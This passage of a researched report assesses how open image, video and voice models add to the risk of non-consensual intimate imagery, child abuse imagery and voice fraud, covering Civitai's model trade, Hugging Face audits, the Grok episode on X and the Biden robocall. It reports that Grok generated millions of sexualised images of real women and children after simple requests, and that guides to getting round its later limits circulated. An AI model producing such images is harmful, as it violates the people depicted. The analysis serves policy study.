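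Not all of this abuse depended on DreamBooth or LoRA. The boys in the Spanish case used nudifying apps, which didn't require them to train a model. Personalisation made it possible to create new scenes of a private person, but finished apps probably did more to bring the abuse into schools. UNICEF, the child-protection network ECPAT and Interpol found that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes within a year, though that total isn't broken down by tool.

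### Losing the training step

If someone has to train a model of a particular person, the training produces a file that other people can find and that a hosting site can refuse or delete. The IWF says investigators can sometimes recover captions or the names of the original photographs from the file, although a careful offender can remove these. *Catch You Everything Everywhere* (2023) proposes hiding a watermark in a word learned by textual inversion to show where the word came from. This could help with files that a cooperative maker or website has marked, but somebody training a model at home to abuse a colleague would have no reason to add a watermark.

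The law can also ban the model file itself. A bill before the British Parliament in early 2026 would make it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply an image generator designed for child sexual abuse. A LoRA trained on a known victim is an obvious example. It would be much harder to apply the offence to a general editing model that millions of people use for holiday pictures, even if an offender had used it to make the same image.

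An editing model can make a fake without a separate model trained on the victim. Before the fake appears, the only material specific to her is an ordinary photograph, perhaps one she posted herself. A website therefore can't search for models of her, and she can't ask for one to be taken down.

The training step hasn't disappeared yet. In December 2025 the IWF's analysts found LoRAs of individual children on a dark web forum, which suggests that offenders still get something from them that a single photograph doesn't provide. But casual users have little reason to train anything if one picture gives a good enough result. Developers, hosting sites and app makers can still limit the editing model itself, but those limits also affect legitimate users, which deleting a LoRA of a woman who never agreed to it does not. Withdrawing a general editing model, for example, also takes it away from people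 who were using it to restore family photographs.

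## Model-sharing sites and the trade in modified models

Someone who wants fake pictures of a famous actress rarely has to train a LoRA of her, because someone else has probably already put one online. Until May 2025, the most likely place to find it was the model-sharing site Civitai. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) reports that by November 2024 the site had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million visitors a month. Its investors included Andreessen Horowitz, a large Silicon Valley venture capital firm.

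### From the developer to the user

Kamachee and colleagues describe a supply chain that starts with the few companies able to train a good base model. Black Forest Labs, for example, released an image generator called Flux with open weights in August 2024. Hobbyists trained LoRA files for it on photographs of particular people and uploaded them to Civitai, where other users could download them and make pictures at home. An app maker can also put a modified model behind a website that undresses people in photographs, so customers never handle the model themselves. Anyone who downloads a model can also alter it and upload the new version.

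Civitai users could pay to generate pictures on the site. They could also train LoRA files there, and Kamachee and colleagues cite the company's own figure of 446,000 trained in 2024. Civitai had the same control over requests for pictures made on its site as the operator of a closed service.

Users cannot tell what a model can draw by looking at its weights file, so the sites gave them other ways to find out. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Civitai showed large sample pictures beside each model and let users rate, like and comment on it. Users could also search by tag and read guides to getting good results. A visitor who knew nothing about training could therefore choose a model by its pictures and run it with somebody else's instructions.

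Studies of model-sharing sites found a large amount of sexual content. Kamachee and colleagues, drawing partly on Wagner and Cetinic (2025), call Civitai by far the most prominent distributor of models specialised for such content. Ghosh and colleagues summarise two other studies of the site. In one, Palmini and colleagues examined 6 million written prompts and found a strong preference for explicit pictures. In the other, Wei and colleagues looked at 87,000 models and 2 million images and found that people who made abusive content often became more prominent on the site.

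### Counting models of real people

The standard count of models that depict real people comes from Hawkins and colleagues, who collected the records of every Civitai model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". Almost all of these were photorealistic models of an identifiable person. By December 2024, 34,439 models had the tag, and they had been downloaded 14,908,183 times since the site opened in November 2022. Four-fifths of the models were LoRA files.

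The finding that 96% of such models depict women comes from a smaller set. Hawkins and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face, a broader site for sharing AI models and data, for models with Stable Diffusion or Flux in their names. They discarded little-used models, including those on Civitai with fewer than 250 downloads, and labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand. Of these, 2,083 depicted real people, and 2,008 of those depicted women. The larger collection probably looks similar, since 97 of its 100 most downloaded models depicted women. But a model of somebody's colleague or classmate would probably have been among those discarded.

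The number of models meant for sexual pictures is harder to establish. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the larger collection "sexy" and well under 1% "nude" or "nsfw" (not safe for work, the usual label for adult content). In the hand-labelled set, 257 of the 2,083 models of real people had names that suggested a sexual purpose, mostly because the person was an adult performer. Civitai's rules forbade sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to be discreet, so the true share is probably higher, but nobody knows by how much.

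A download shows that somebody wanted the file, but not that they made a picture with it, that the picture was sexual, or that anyone else saw it. One person may have downloaded dozens of models and used none, or downloaded one and made thousands of pictures. The total also misses copies that people passed on privately. The 100 most popular models, about 0.3% of the collection, account for nearly 10% of downloads.

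All these files came from only 2,804 people, so a small group with some skill was serving a very large audience. About half of them had uploaded just one model, though one person had uploaded 975.

### Paying someone else to make the model

People who couldn't find the model they wanted could pay someone to make it. In late 2023, Civitai introduced "bounties", which let users describe a model or picture and offer a reward in Buzz, the site's currency, for the best entry. *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People*, an article by the technology news site 404 Media, describes early requests for depictions of celebrities and social media influencers, almost all of them women. At least one request was for a private person with no significant presence online.

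Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 requests from about the first 15 months. About 62% asked for a LoRA and 30% for pictures, so most buyers wanted a tool they could use again. Adult content made up 48% of requests, and by September 2024 it was more than half of each week's total. The adult category follows Civitai's own ratings, which cover graphic violence as well as sex.

Real people were the subject of 323 requests, or about 7%. Women were the targets in 289 of these and men in 31. Only 24 were openly for adult content, but that is probably an undercount. The language model the researchers used to sort the requests refused to process very explicit pictures, so it could search only the titles and descriptions of requests that contained them. A buyer could also ask for an ordinary likeness and use it later to make sexual pictures.

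The recorded rewards averaged between $5 and $6 and totalled about $27,000, although comments suggest that some buyers paid extra elsewhere. The market was tiny, but it let people with no technical skill get a custom model for a few dollars. The site had no good way to check whether the person depicted had consented. When other users questioned the ethics of one request, the buyer replied that the woman in the pictures was his wife.

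### Which video models people use

To find out which open video models people use for sexual content, Kamachee and colleagues counted search results for the names of ten popular model families. They searched three general Reddit forums about AI images and video and three sexual ones, then Civitai and a separate site that archives Civitai's models. They divided each family's share of the sexual results by its share of the other results. A ratio above 1 means the family turns up more often in sexual content than its general popularity would suggest.

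The table gives the share of sexual results, the share of other results and their ratio (in brackets) for the four families that Kamachee and colleagues single out.

| Model family | Reddit | Models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 40% and 16% (2.54) | 62% and 41% (1.50) | 94% and 91% (1.04) |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 46% and 24% (1.90) | 8% and 9% (0.89) | no figure |
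| HunyuanVideo | 6% and 9% (0.70) | 16% and 24% (0.67) | 5% and 3% (1.48) |
| LTX-Video | 0.5% and 11% (0.04) | 6% and 3% (2.33) | 1% and 6% (0.17) |

Alibaba's Wan is the only model with a ratio above 1 on all three measures. It accounts for nearly all the sexual videos counted on Civitai, but also for nearly all the other videos, so its share mostly reflects its general popularity. The evidence against HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video is weaker, since each has a ratio above 1 on only one measure.

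Kamachee and colleagues also give a second set of Reddit ratios in a footnote comparing open models with Grok Imagine, xAI's closed video generator. There, Wan's ratio is 1.39 instead of 2.54, and Stable Video Diffusion's is 1.04 instead of 1.90. The higher figures match the percentages in the paper's table. Both lower figures are about 55% of the higher ones, as they would be if the footnote divided raw numbers of results instead of shares. If so, Grok's ratio of 0.58 would be roughly 1 on the table's scale. Wan's results would still lean much further towards the sexual forums, but Grok would no longer look unusually rare there.

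All these figures are proxies. A search result may be a post that only mentions a model, and most sexual AI video may not depict a real person. Kamachee and colleagues assume that a model popular for sexual content is also popular for NCII, because searching for NCII directly would raise ethical and legal problems. They looked at more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups, but most gave no usable counts. Their results are good evidence that Wan was the leading open model for sexual video on these public sites in late 2025, but they don't measure how many people it was used against.

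### Civitai's ban

Civitai's early rules forbade showing real people in "any mature or suggestive context" and let people ask for their likeness to be removed. But as Hawkins and colleagues point out, the rules covered the pictures on the site, not what a model could do once downloaded. A model that could make sexual pictures of an actress could stay up if its sample pictures were decent. Hugging Face's written rules were stricter and banned content published without the consent of the people represented, but Hawkins and colleagues still found almost 200 models of real people there.

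Companies that Civitai depended on began to pressure it in December 2023. OctoML, which supplied the computing for Civitai's image generation, had known that users were making sexual pictures of real people and images that "could be categorized as child pornography". Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider* reports that OctoML first introduced new restrictions, then ended the relationship within days of the story becoming public. Civitai banned paid requests for content depicting real people in August 2024, but Ghosh and colleagues found that they continued.

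Payment companies had more effect. In spring 2025, they pressured Civitai into banning several kinds of extreme content, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* describes. Civitai also stopped users earning money from content showing real people and made that content harder to find. It still lost its card processor and had to stop taking card payments on 23 May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

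On 22 May, Civitai announced in *Policy Update* (2025) that it was removing all models and images of real people, including innocent ones. It described the change as "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". The company also cited new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. But reporters had been documenting the abuse since 2023, so the timing suggests that the loss of card payments was the main reason.

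Uploaders kept access to their own files for a short time after the announcement, and other users already had copies. Some of them organised to save the models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that they re-uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, whose rules already forbade such models. Kamachee and colleagues say some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. Five thousand is about 15% of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai in December 2024. The ban broke up the largest public collection, but nobody knows how many of the other models people kept privately or moved elsewhere.

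### Enforcement in 2026

Civitai's enforcement still had gaps in February 2026. Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn; authorities stepping in*, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that people could find deepfake requests and the responses to them on the site. In May, Kamachee and colleagues searched model names on Civitai and Hugging Face for words often associated with NCII and AI CSAM. They found over 29,000 models, mostly on Civitai. Some of the words are common, so the total is a poor estimate of how many models were made for abuse.

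The more worrying evidence from 2026 concerns models on Hugging Face that aren't made to depict particular people. The site's Spaces feature lets visitors run a model in their browser without downloading it. In June, the European nonprofit AI Forensics gave the nine most popular image-editing Spaces an AI-generated picture of a woman and asked them to undress her. Seven did, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. Only 3% of the Spaces that AI Forensics audited had any check on the pictures they produced.

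AI Forensics then set up its own image-editing Space, which had no label suggesting adult use and recorded requests without making any pictures. Within a week it received 1,081 requests, of which 73% were sexual. Most of the sexual requests asked it to undress the person in an uploaded photograph, and 6.7% of them, or about 53, targeted a minor. These figures show how quickly people found an ordinary-looking tool and tried to abuse it, but not what share of visitors wanted such pictures, because a few persistent users may have sent many of the requests. Civitai's ban would not have stopped any of this, because an editing model needs only a photograph of the victim.

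### Whether the sites can control the trade

Kamachee and colleagues argue that sites should remove abusive models even though determined users will find them elsewhere. They compare this with online piracy, where one review found that removing links to pirated films and music from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. Many people who make NCII are teenagers with little technical skill, who may give up if the tools are harder to find.

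The comparison with film piracy is only partly convincing, because someone who can't find a pirated film can rent it, while a person who wants fake nudes of a classmate has no legal substitute and may try another app. No one has yet measured whether Civitai's ban reduced the number of pictures made or people harmed.

There is better evidence that a site can keep some material off its own pages when it tries. Civitai banned photorealistic depictions of minors well before it banned models of real adults. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for AI CSAM and removing another five to ten models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no model on the site designed for photorealistic depictions of minors. People who make such models may have hidden their purpose or shared them elsewhere, as the LoRA files on the dark web suggest.

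Pressure from payment companies got results, but relying on it has drawbacks. These companies have little hold over a site that doesn't need card payments, and they can demand changes that have nothing to do with victims. Civitai's ban also removed models that people had made of themselves. Hawkins and colleagues suggest a narrower rule requiring uploaders to show that the person depicted had consented. They also suggest banning repeat offenders, which could work well against someone with 975 models but would do little about the many people who upload one.

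The sites have the most control over pictures made on their own pages. Hugging Face, for example, could require every public Space that edits photographs to check its output before showing it. A user with a good graphics card could still run the same model at home, but someone who relied on the browser version would have to find another service or learn to install the model.

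## What open image models added to older tools and closed services

The marginal risk of open release is the harm that would not have happened without it. Hawkins and colleagues counted 15 million downloads on Civitai, but that count doesn't measure marginal risk, because some of those users would otherwise have turned to Photoshop, a nudifying app or a closed service, and some would have done nothing.

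Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing how much risk open models add beyond older tools and closed services. They adapted the steps from threat analysis in computer security and tried them on two kinds of misuse. One was non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) made by digitally altering pictures of real people. The other was automated vulnerability detection, in which software searches other programs for flaws an attacker could exploit.

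### Six steps and two verdicts

| Step | NCII | Automated vulnerability detection |
|---|---|---|
| Threat: who would do what, and with what resources | Individuals and online groups making sexual pictures of public figures and people they know | Lone hackers, small groups and state-backed attackers looking for flaws |
| Existing risk, without open models | Photoshop and face-swapping tools, with some offenders using the results for extortion | Automated tools that skilled attackers have used for years |
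| Existing defences | Social media sites can remove known images, but the software is already widespread | Several layers of protection, and rewards for people who report flaws |
| Evidence of added risk | "Vast amounts" of NCII, models of specific people, and less need for expertise | No known case of malicious users succeeding with open models |
| Ease of defence against the added risk | Nobody can stop general image models spreading, but sites can remove models tailored for NCII | Defenders can use language models to find flaws and explain malicious code |
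| Assumptions and uncertainty | People will go on misusing models already released, even if later ones are safer | Defenders will keep better access to the best tools, and better models won't dramatically change the balance |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models posed considerable marginal risk for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which seemed hard to defend against. They judged the marginal risk low for vulnerability detection. Attackers already had fuzzers, programs that feed software large numbers of strange inputs until something breaks. Defenders had them too, and a company can test its own product and repair flaws before anyone exploits them. A woman whose photographs are online has no similar way to stop a stranger from making a fake intimate image of her.

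Both conclusions were preliminary. The conclusion about NCII relies heavily on press reports, and Kapoor and colleagues give no number for the "vast amounts". The conclusion about software flaws describes the models of February 2024 and depends on defenders keeping their advantage. Language models have improved so much since then that the analysis would need redoing before it could be applied to current ones.

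A finding of considerable marginal risk isn't a recommendation against release. Kapoor and colleagues say their steps for assessing marginal risk provide no way to weigh it against the benefits of release, or to count what people lose if a developer keeps a model closed. The steps also can't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

What image generators added looks quite different depending on what open models are compared with. Kapoor and colleagues mainly use a world without open foundation models, their term for general models with public weights, as the baseline. They also allow a comparison with closed services, but warn against assuming that those services are safe.

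### Compared with Photoshop and the Telegram bot

Open image models required much less skill than Photoshop, because a person could download and run someone else's LoRA instead of learning to make a convincing fake by hand. But the automated Telegram account mentioned earlier had already removed the need for skill. By 2020, two years before Stable Diffusion came out, it had made more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Installing Stable Diffusion in August 2022 probably took more technical confidence than sending a photograph to that account.

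The change in speed matters most to someone who wants many pictures. In Photoshop, each new fake takes about as much work as the last. With a LoRA, most of the work comes at the start. If training takes T minutes and each picture then takes t minutes, the average time for n pictures is:

average time = T/n + t

Suppose a careful Photoshop fake takes two hours, so a hundred would take 200 hours. If training a LoRA takes 15 minutes, which is the hobbyists' optimistic figure, and each picture takes one minute, a hundred would take just under two hours. Someone who downloads a finished LoRA skips the training. This speed lets a person keep trying until the likeness is good, or make pictures of a whole class. The harm doesn't necessarily grow a hundredfold, because a hundred pictures of one woman may not hurt her a hundred times as much as one picture.

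Open models differed from the bot more clearly in realism and range than in speed, since the bot was fast too. The early nudifying tools altered one existing photograph, often badly. A personalised image model could show the same woman in a new place and pose, and better base models made the result more convincing. Open models also freed users from depending on one operator, since nobody can shut down a copy of Stable Diffusion on someone's home computer the way Telegram could have closed the bot's account.

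The older tools are an imperfect baseline because much of the software behind face-swapping and the early nudifying apps was also open. Counting that software as part of the "existing risk" gives only the harm that open image models added. The total harm from open release must be larger, because it includes the harm done by publishing the earlier code.

### Compared with DALL-E 2

The added risk of Stable Diffusion looks large compared with DALL-E 2, since there is no sign that people used DALL-E 2 to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) on a similar scale. But only some of OpenAI's precautions required a closed service.

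Stability AI could also have removed explicit pictures from its training data and still published the weights, but only whoever controls the computer running the model can refuse a request or close an abusive account. OpenAI also decided whether users could train its model on new pictures, whereas anyone with Stable Diffusion's weights could train it to generate pictures of a neighbour.

Isolating the effect of access would require releasing the same model both openly and through a closed service to similar groups of users, and nobody has done that. The closest thing to a test of a permissive generator behind a closed service came more than three years after Stable Diffusion's release.

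### Grok

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI (renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence in October 2026), has a public account on Musk's social network, X. In late December 2025, users began asking it in public replies to undress women and children in photographs that other people had posted. The account posted the altered pictures in the same conversations, where the people in them and their followers could see them.

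*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), reports that interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok's account had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days and posted more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many.

Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexual. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) examined an early sample for AI Forensics, the nonprofit that later tested Hugging Face. The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, estimated totals.

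| | Bouchaud | Conger and colleagues | CCDH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 25 December to 1 January | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images examined | 20,000 | 525,000 | 20,000 |
| What counted | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of anyone |
| Share | 53% | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | None | 1.8 million of 4.4 million | 3 million of 4.6 million |

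The two totals are closer than they look because CCDH's included men and children. Its figure for women alone was almost two million, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, compared with the New York Times figure of 1.8 million over a slightly shorter period.

CCDH's sample was large enough that chance has little effect on its main estimate of three million sexualised images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the 20,000 images sampled were sexualised. If the sample was random, the true total is probably within about 30,000 of the estimate. The estimate of about 23,000 sexualised images of children is less certain because it comes from only 101 pictures. Under the same assumption, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

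The definition of "sexualised" makes a much bigger difference. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that CCDH counted any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, and used an AI tool to sort the sample. CCDH didn't examine the requests or the original photographs, so it couldn't tell whether a picture showed a real person, whether that person had agreed, or whether the original was already sexual. The New York Times also used AI models to classify images, though its reporters checked a selection by hand. Neither total is a count of NCII or of victims, and neither includes pictures that people made privately on Grok's website or app.

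People already cite the figures as evidence of more than they show. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 CSAM images. But CCDH had estimated the number of sexualised images of children, a category that included images of children in swimwear, and its researchers had taken steps to avoid viewing CSAM.

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection later searched links to Grok's images and found 65 sexualised or exploitative pictures of children, according to The Indian Express' *Despite pledges from Musk, child sexual abuse material persists on X*. The search was a spot check, so 65 is a minimum. Users had also asked Grok to alter clothed photographs of known abuse victims.

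Even with these limits, Grok's numbers are very large for a closed service. Conger and colleagues compare them with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual material, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the forum hosted sexual videos and many of the Grok images showed people in bikinis. But people had to seek out the forum, while Grok's pictures appeared on a major social network, often in replies to the pictured woman's own post.

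The requests appear to have come from a broad group of users rather than a few determined specialists. About 8,500 users had requested the 20,000 images in Bouchaud's sample, an average of fewer than three each. Only 6% of the images showed public figures, which suggests that many of the people depicted were ordinary users of X. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) adds that simple requests worked, so people didn't have to trick the system.

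### What the Grok case changes

Grok showed that keeping a model's weights private is not enough to prevent mass abuse. Compared with Grok as it operated in early January 2026, open models added little for someone who wanted a fake image of a classmate in a bikini. Grok was easier to use than anything on Civitai and, unlike a model on a home computer, it published the result.

Operators differ in which requests their chatbots refuse. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a test by nine reporters after X announced new restrictions. The reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and told it that the people pictured had not consented. Grok at times produced sexualized images, while the chatbots of OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same or nearly the same requests every time. The full results appear in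 the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*.

Virginia and Oregon sued xAI in November 2026. Virginia alleges that the company left out standard safeguards to attract users. Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* reports the state's claim that Grok was instructed to "assume good intent". xAI says that "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool and that the company acted promptly. No court had ruled on these claims when the states sued, but AI Forensics found that simple requests worked, so it is hard to blame clever users for most of what happened in January.

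A closed model is therefore one that its owner controls, whether carefully or not. Open release added a lot of risk compared with a service run like DALL-E 2 and much less compared with one run like Grok. The comparison with DALL-E 2 seems more relevant for most of the period since 2022, because experts on online harassment told Conger and colleagues that the scale and public nature of the Grok episode were unique. Nudifying websites were another alternative to open models, but many of them ran on open software.

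### After X restricted Grok

On about 8 January, X limited image generation by the Grok account to paying users. On 14 January it said it would no longer let people use the account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics found that people in minimal attire appeared in about half of the account's images in late December and in fewer than 10% by 13 or 14 January. The account was also producing fewer images by then, so the number of such pictures must have dropped by more than four-fifths.

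The announcement of 14 January can't explain most of that fall, because AI Forensics measured it on that day and the day before. The payment requirement or some unannounced change to the system probably explains it. Users with verified accounts had requested 22% of the images before the restriction and requested nearly all of them afterwards. AI Forensics complained that X had made money from the restriction instead of removing the ability to make the images.

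The restrictions also left gaps. Conger and colleagues found that the public account now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Users could still make sexual images in private on Grok's own website and app, where AI Forensics had found much more explicit material than on X, including full nudity.

In the Reuters test, Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 requests (82%) between 14 and 16 January, and to 29 of 43 (67%) on 27 and 28 January. With so few requests, the fall could be due to chance. The reporters didn't ask for nudity or sexual acts, so the test didn't measure how Grok would have responded to those requests.

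Later reports are weaker evidence that people were still making new images. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, along with public guides to getting round the new limits. The company was therefore still hosting such material five months after its promise, though some of the pictures may have been old. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that the pictures disappeared after reporters asked about them.

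X's response was late and incomplete, but it greatly reduced the abuse in public replies within about two weeks. Stability AI could not have made a similar change to copies of Stable Diffusion that people had already downloaded.

### Why some offenders avoid closed services

The many people who turned to Grok in January made their requests in public, under usernames. Offenders who make child sexual abuse material (CSAM) have much more reason to hide. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) calls open models their "tool of choice", because these models run on an offender's own computer, where no company checks the requests or the pictures.

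IWF analysts also found offenders on dark web forums warning one another against cloud services, including xAI's Grok Imagine. Some forums ban members who try to use such services to make CSAM. Their users worry that the provider will keep records and that the police will trace them.

They have good reason to worry. According to The Indian Express, X says it has reported 1.3 million images to the American clearing house for child abuse reports in 2026, leading to 543 arrests. These company figures cover all suspected CSAM on X, not only images made with Grok. But NDTV's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX* reports that the company is suing at least two people whom it accuses of using Grok to make CSAM, which required some way of identifying them.

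For these offenders, a closed service is a poor substitute for an open model, even if it can produce the same image. On one forum in December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 models for making abuse imagery, some trained on known victims. Even a closed service that allowed such files would have a record of everyone who used them.

This is probably the best evidence that open weights add risk even when a permissive closed service exists. It comes from analysts' observations of particular forums, so it doesn't show what share of all offenders prefer open models. The most careful offenders may also discuss their methods more than others do. The Canadian review showed that other people did use Grok to make sexualised images of children. Fear of being traced seems to keep experienced offenders away from closed services, but not careless or impulsive ones.

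The IWF says open models lag several months behind the best commercial ones, and that the gap is narrowing. Offenders who insist on privacy may therefore have to accept somewhat worse pictures for a while. Each new open release matters more to them than a comparison of picture quality alone would suggest, because they were never willing to use the better closed models.

### The moving baseline

If each new open model is judged by what it adds to existing tools, and those tools include the last open model, every release may look nearly harmless even as the total harm keeps growing.

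Let R₀ be the amount of harm before the first open image model, and let R₁, R₂ and so on up to Rₙ be the amounts after each release. If everything else stays the same, release number k adds Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁. Added together, the increases give:

(R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) = Rₙ − R₀

Suppose each release raises the harm by 5%, which would be very hard to detect in the available data. After 20 releases, the harm would be about 2.65 times its original level, although no developer's release would have looked serious on its own.

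Something like this could have happened with video. When Tencent released its smaller HunyuanVideo model in November 2025, it could have pointed out that Alibaba's Wan was already available and ran on similar hardware. Alibaba could have pointed to Tencent's first model. But together, these releases let people do much that they couldn't do with the face-swapping tools of 2017.

A developer deciding whether to publish one more image model can't withdraw the earlier ones, so it can reasonably ask what this release would add. A government writing a rule for all future releases has to consider their combined effect. The developer's answer is also incomplete if the next company will use its model to justify another release.

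Kapoor and colleagues' method doesn't require a baseline that moves with each new release. The second and third of its six steps describe the risks and defences in a world without any open foundation models, including earlier ones. But the method also allows other baselines, so a developer could follow all six steps and still choose the one that makes its model look least risky. Anyone using the method should therefore state the baseline, and preferably give results against both the last model and a world without open models.

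A small increase isn't always an artefact of the baseline, because a slightly better model may add very little once anyone can make a convincing fake from one photograph. A fixed baseline helps distinguish the two cases, because if abuse has levelled off, the total difference from R₀ will also stop growing.

That total is hard to estimate because some of the change since August 2022 would have happened without open models, as older tools and closed services improved. The right comparison is between the actual 2026 and one in which developers had kept their image models closed. Nobody can observe that alternative, and Grok makes it harder to imagine, because a company might have launched a permissive image editor anyway.

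Closed services can lower the standard in the same way. After Grok, the developer of an open editing model can say that people already had a tool for undressing strangers in photos, and the operator of the next permissive service can say the same about open models. If each uses the other as its baseline, both can become more permissive while appearing to add little risk.

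## What open voice-cloning models added

Companies already sold cheap voice-cloning services with weak controls by January 2024, whereas Grok became a permissive closed alternative to open image models only in late 2025. The marginal risk of an open voice model therefore depends mostly on what it offers that a $5 subscription to one of those services doesn't.

### From a short recording to a payment

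Like the identity adapters for faces, current voice models need only a sample of a voice to copy it, and no longer have to be trained on each new speaker. The documentation for VibeVoice, an open model that Microsoft released in August 2025, describes the process. The model first compresses the sample from 24,000 measurements a second to 7.5 lists of numbers a second, so a ten-second sample becomes 75 lists. A language model uses these lists and the text of the new speech to predict how the audio should continue, and other parts turn the result back into sound. The new speech has the same voice as the sample because the model has learned to keep each speaker's voice consistent.

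A fraudster can take a voice sample from a TikTok or YouTube video, as NBC Miami points out. The model supplies only the voice, so he still has to write a script, make the call, convince the victim to send money, and collect it without the bank or the police stopping him. Callers posed as grandchildren in trouble long before voice cloning, relying on a bad line and a frightened listener, so some victims would have paid anyway. A clone probably matters most when the victim would otherwise have noticed that the voice was wrong.

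### The Biden robocall

One case from January 2024 is documented at almost every step, though it aimed to keep people from voting rather than to take their money. Two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, thousands of voters got a call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. According to the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the FCC, the American telephone regulator, a political consultant named Steve Kramer wrote the script and included "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's. Kramer paid Paul Carpenter, a street magician, $150 to make the recording with the commercial service ElevenLabs. Carpenter later said the work took less than 20 minutes and cost him $1, according to the journalism institute Poynter.

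Kramer also needed a list of likely voters, a company to place the calls and a believable number to show on people's phones. He took the number from the campaign-finance filing of a group supporting Biden. The company had started 9,581 calls by 7:12 that evening.

Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024), in *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs—valued at $1.1 billion—to ban account*, report that ElevenLabs' own detection tool gave the phone recording a 2% likelihood of being synthetic or made with its technology. Pindrop, a company that detects voice fraud, removed the background noise and silences, cut the recording into 155 quarter-second pieces, and compared them with samples from more than 100 speech systems. It concluded that the audio almost certainly came from ElevenLabs. ElevenLabs' tool then rated the cleaned recording an 84% match. A person familiar with the matter told Murphy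 and colleagues that ElevenLabs had traced the clip to a user and suspended the account. Because the company required a credit card for voice cloning, it should also have had a payment record.

If Carpenter had run an open model at home, Pindrop might still have identified the software, but no company would have had an account to trace or suspend. But according to the FCC, investigators also traced the calls to Kramer through telephone company records, which would have existed whatever software had made the voice. They followed the calls back from Lingo Telecom through two other telephone companies to Kramer, the client who had ordered them.

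The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for using a false caller number with intent to cause harm, an offence that doesn't require a cloned voice. Lingo agreed to pay $1 million. New Hampshire charged Kramer with 11 counts of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him on all counts (NHPR, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, 2025). He had told the jurors he meant the calls as a warning about AI.

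### What the commercial services asked for

In March 2025, Consumer Reports published a test of six voice-cloning products, announced in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo required little more than ticking a box to confirm a legal right to clone the voice, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). Resemble AI required a live recording, but the testers got past this by playing an existing recording from a computer. Descript required the user to record a specific consent statement. NBC Miami calls this somewhat effective, since someone without consent would first have to fake the statement with another service. That would not have been hard with the four services that required little more than a ticked box.

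The services also didn't always know who their customers were. Claburn reports in The Register that Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript opened an account for anyone who gave a name and an email address. A customer who used a false name and a new email account would leave investigators with much less information than ElevenLabs had on Carpenter.

The table compares this kind of service with VibeVoice. The ElevenLabs price and sample come from *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025). The memory figure comes from *VibeVoice*, AEmotion Studio's notes to a copy of the model.

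| | VibeVoice, run at home | Cheap commercial service |
|---|---|---|
| Voice sample | One reference recording | Two short recordings in a test of ElevenLabs |
| Price | Free, but the larger version needs about 8 gigabytes of graphics memory even when compressed | As little as $5 a month at ElevenLabs |
| Consent check | Written terms that rule out impersonation without recorded consent | Usually a ticked box |
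| Records of use | None with the developer | An account, sometimes with a payment card |
| Power to stop a user | None | The company can close the account |

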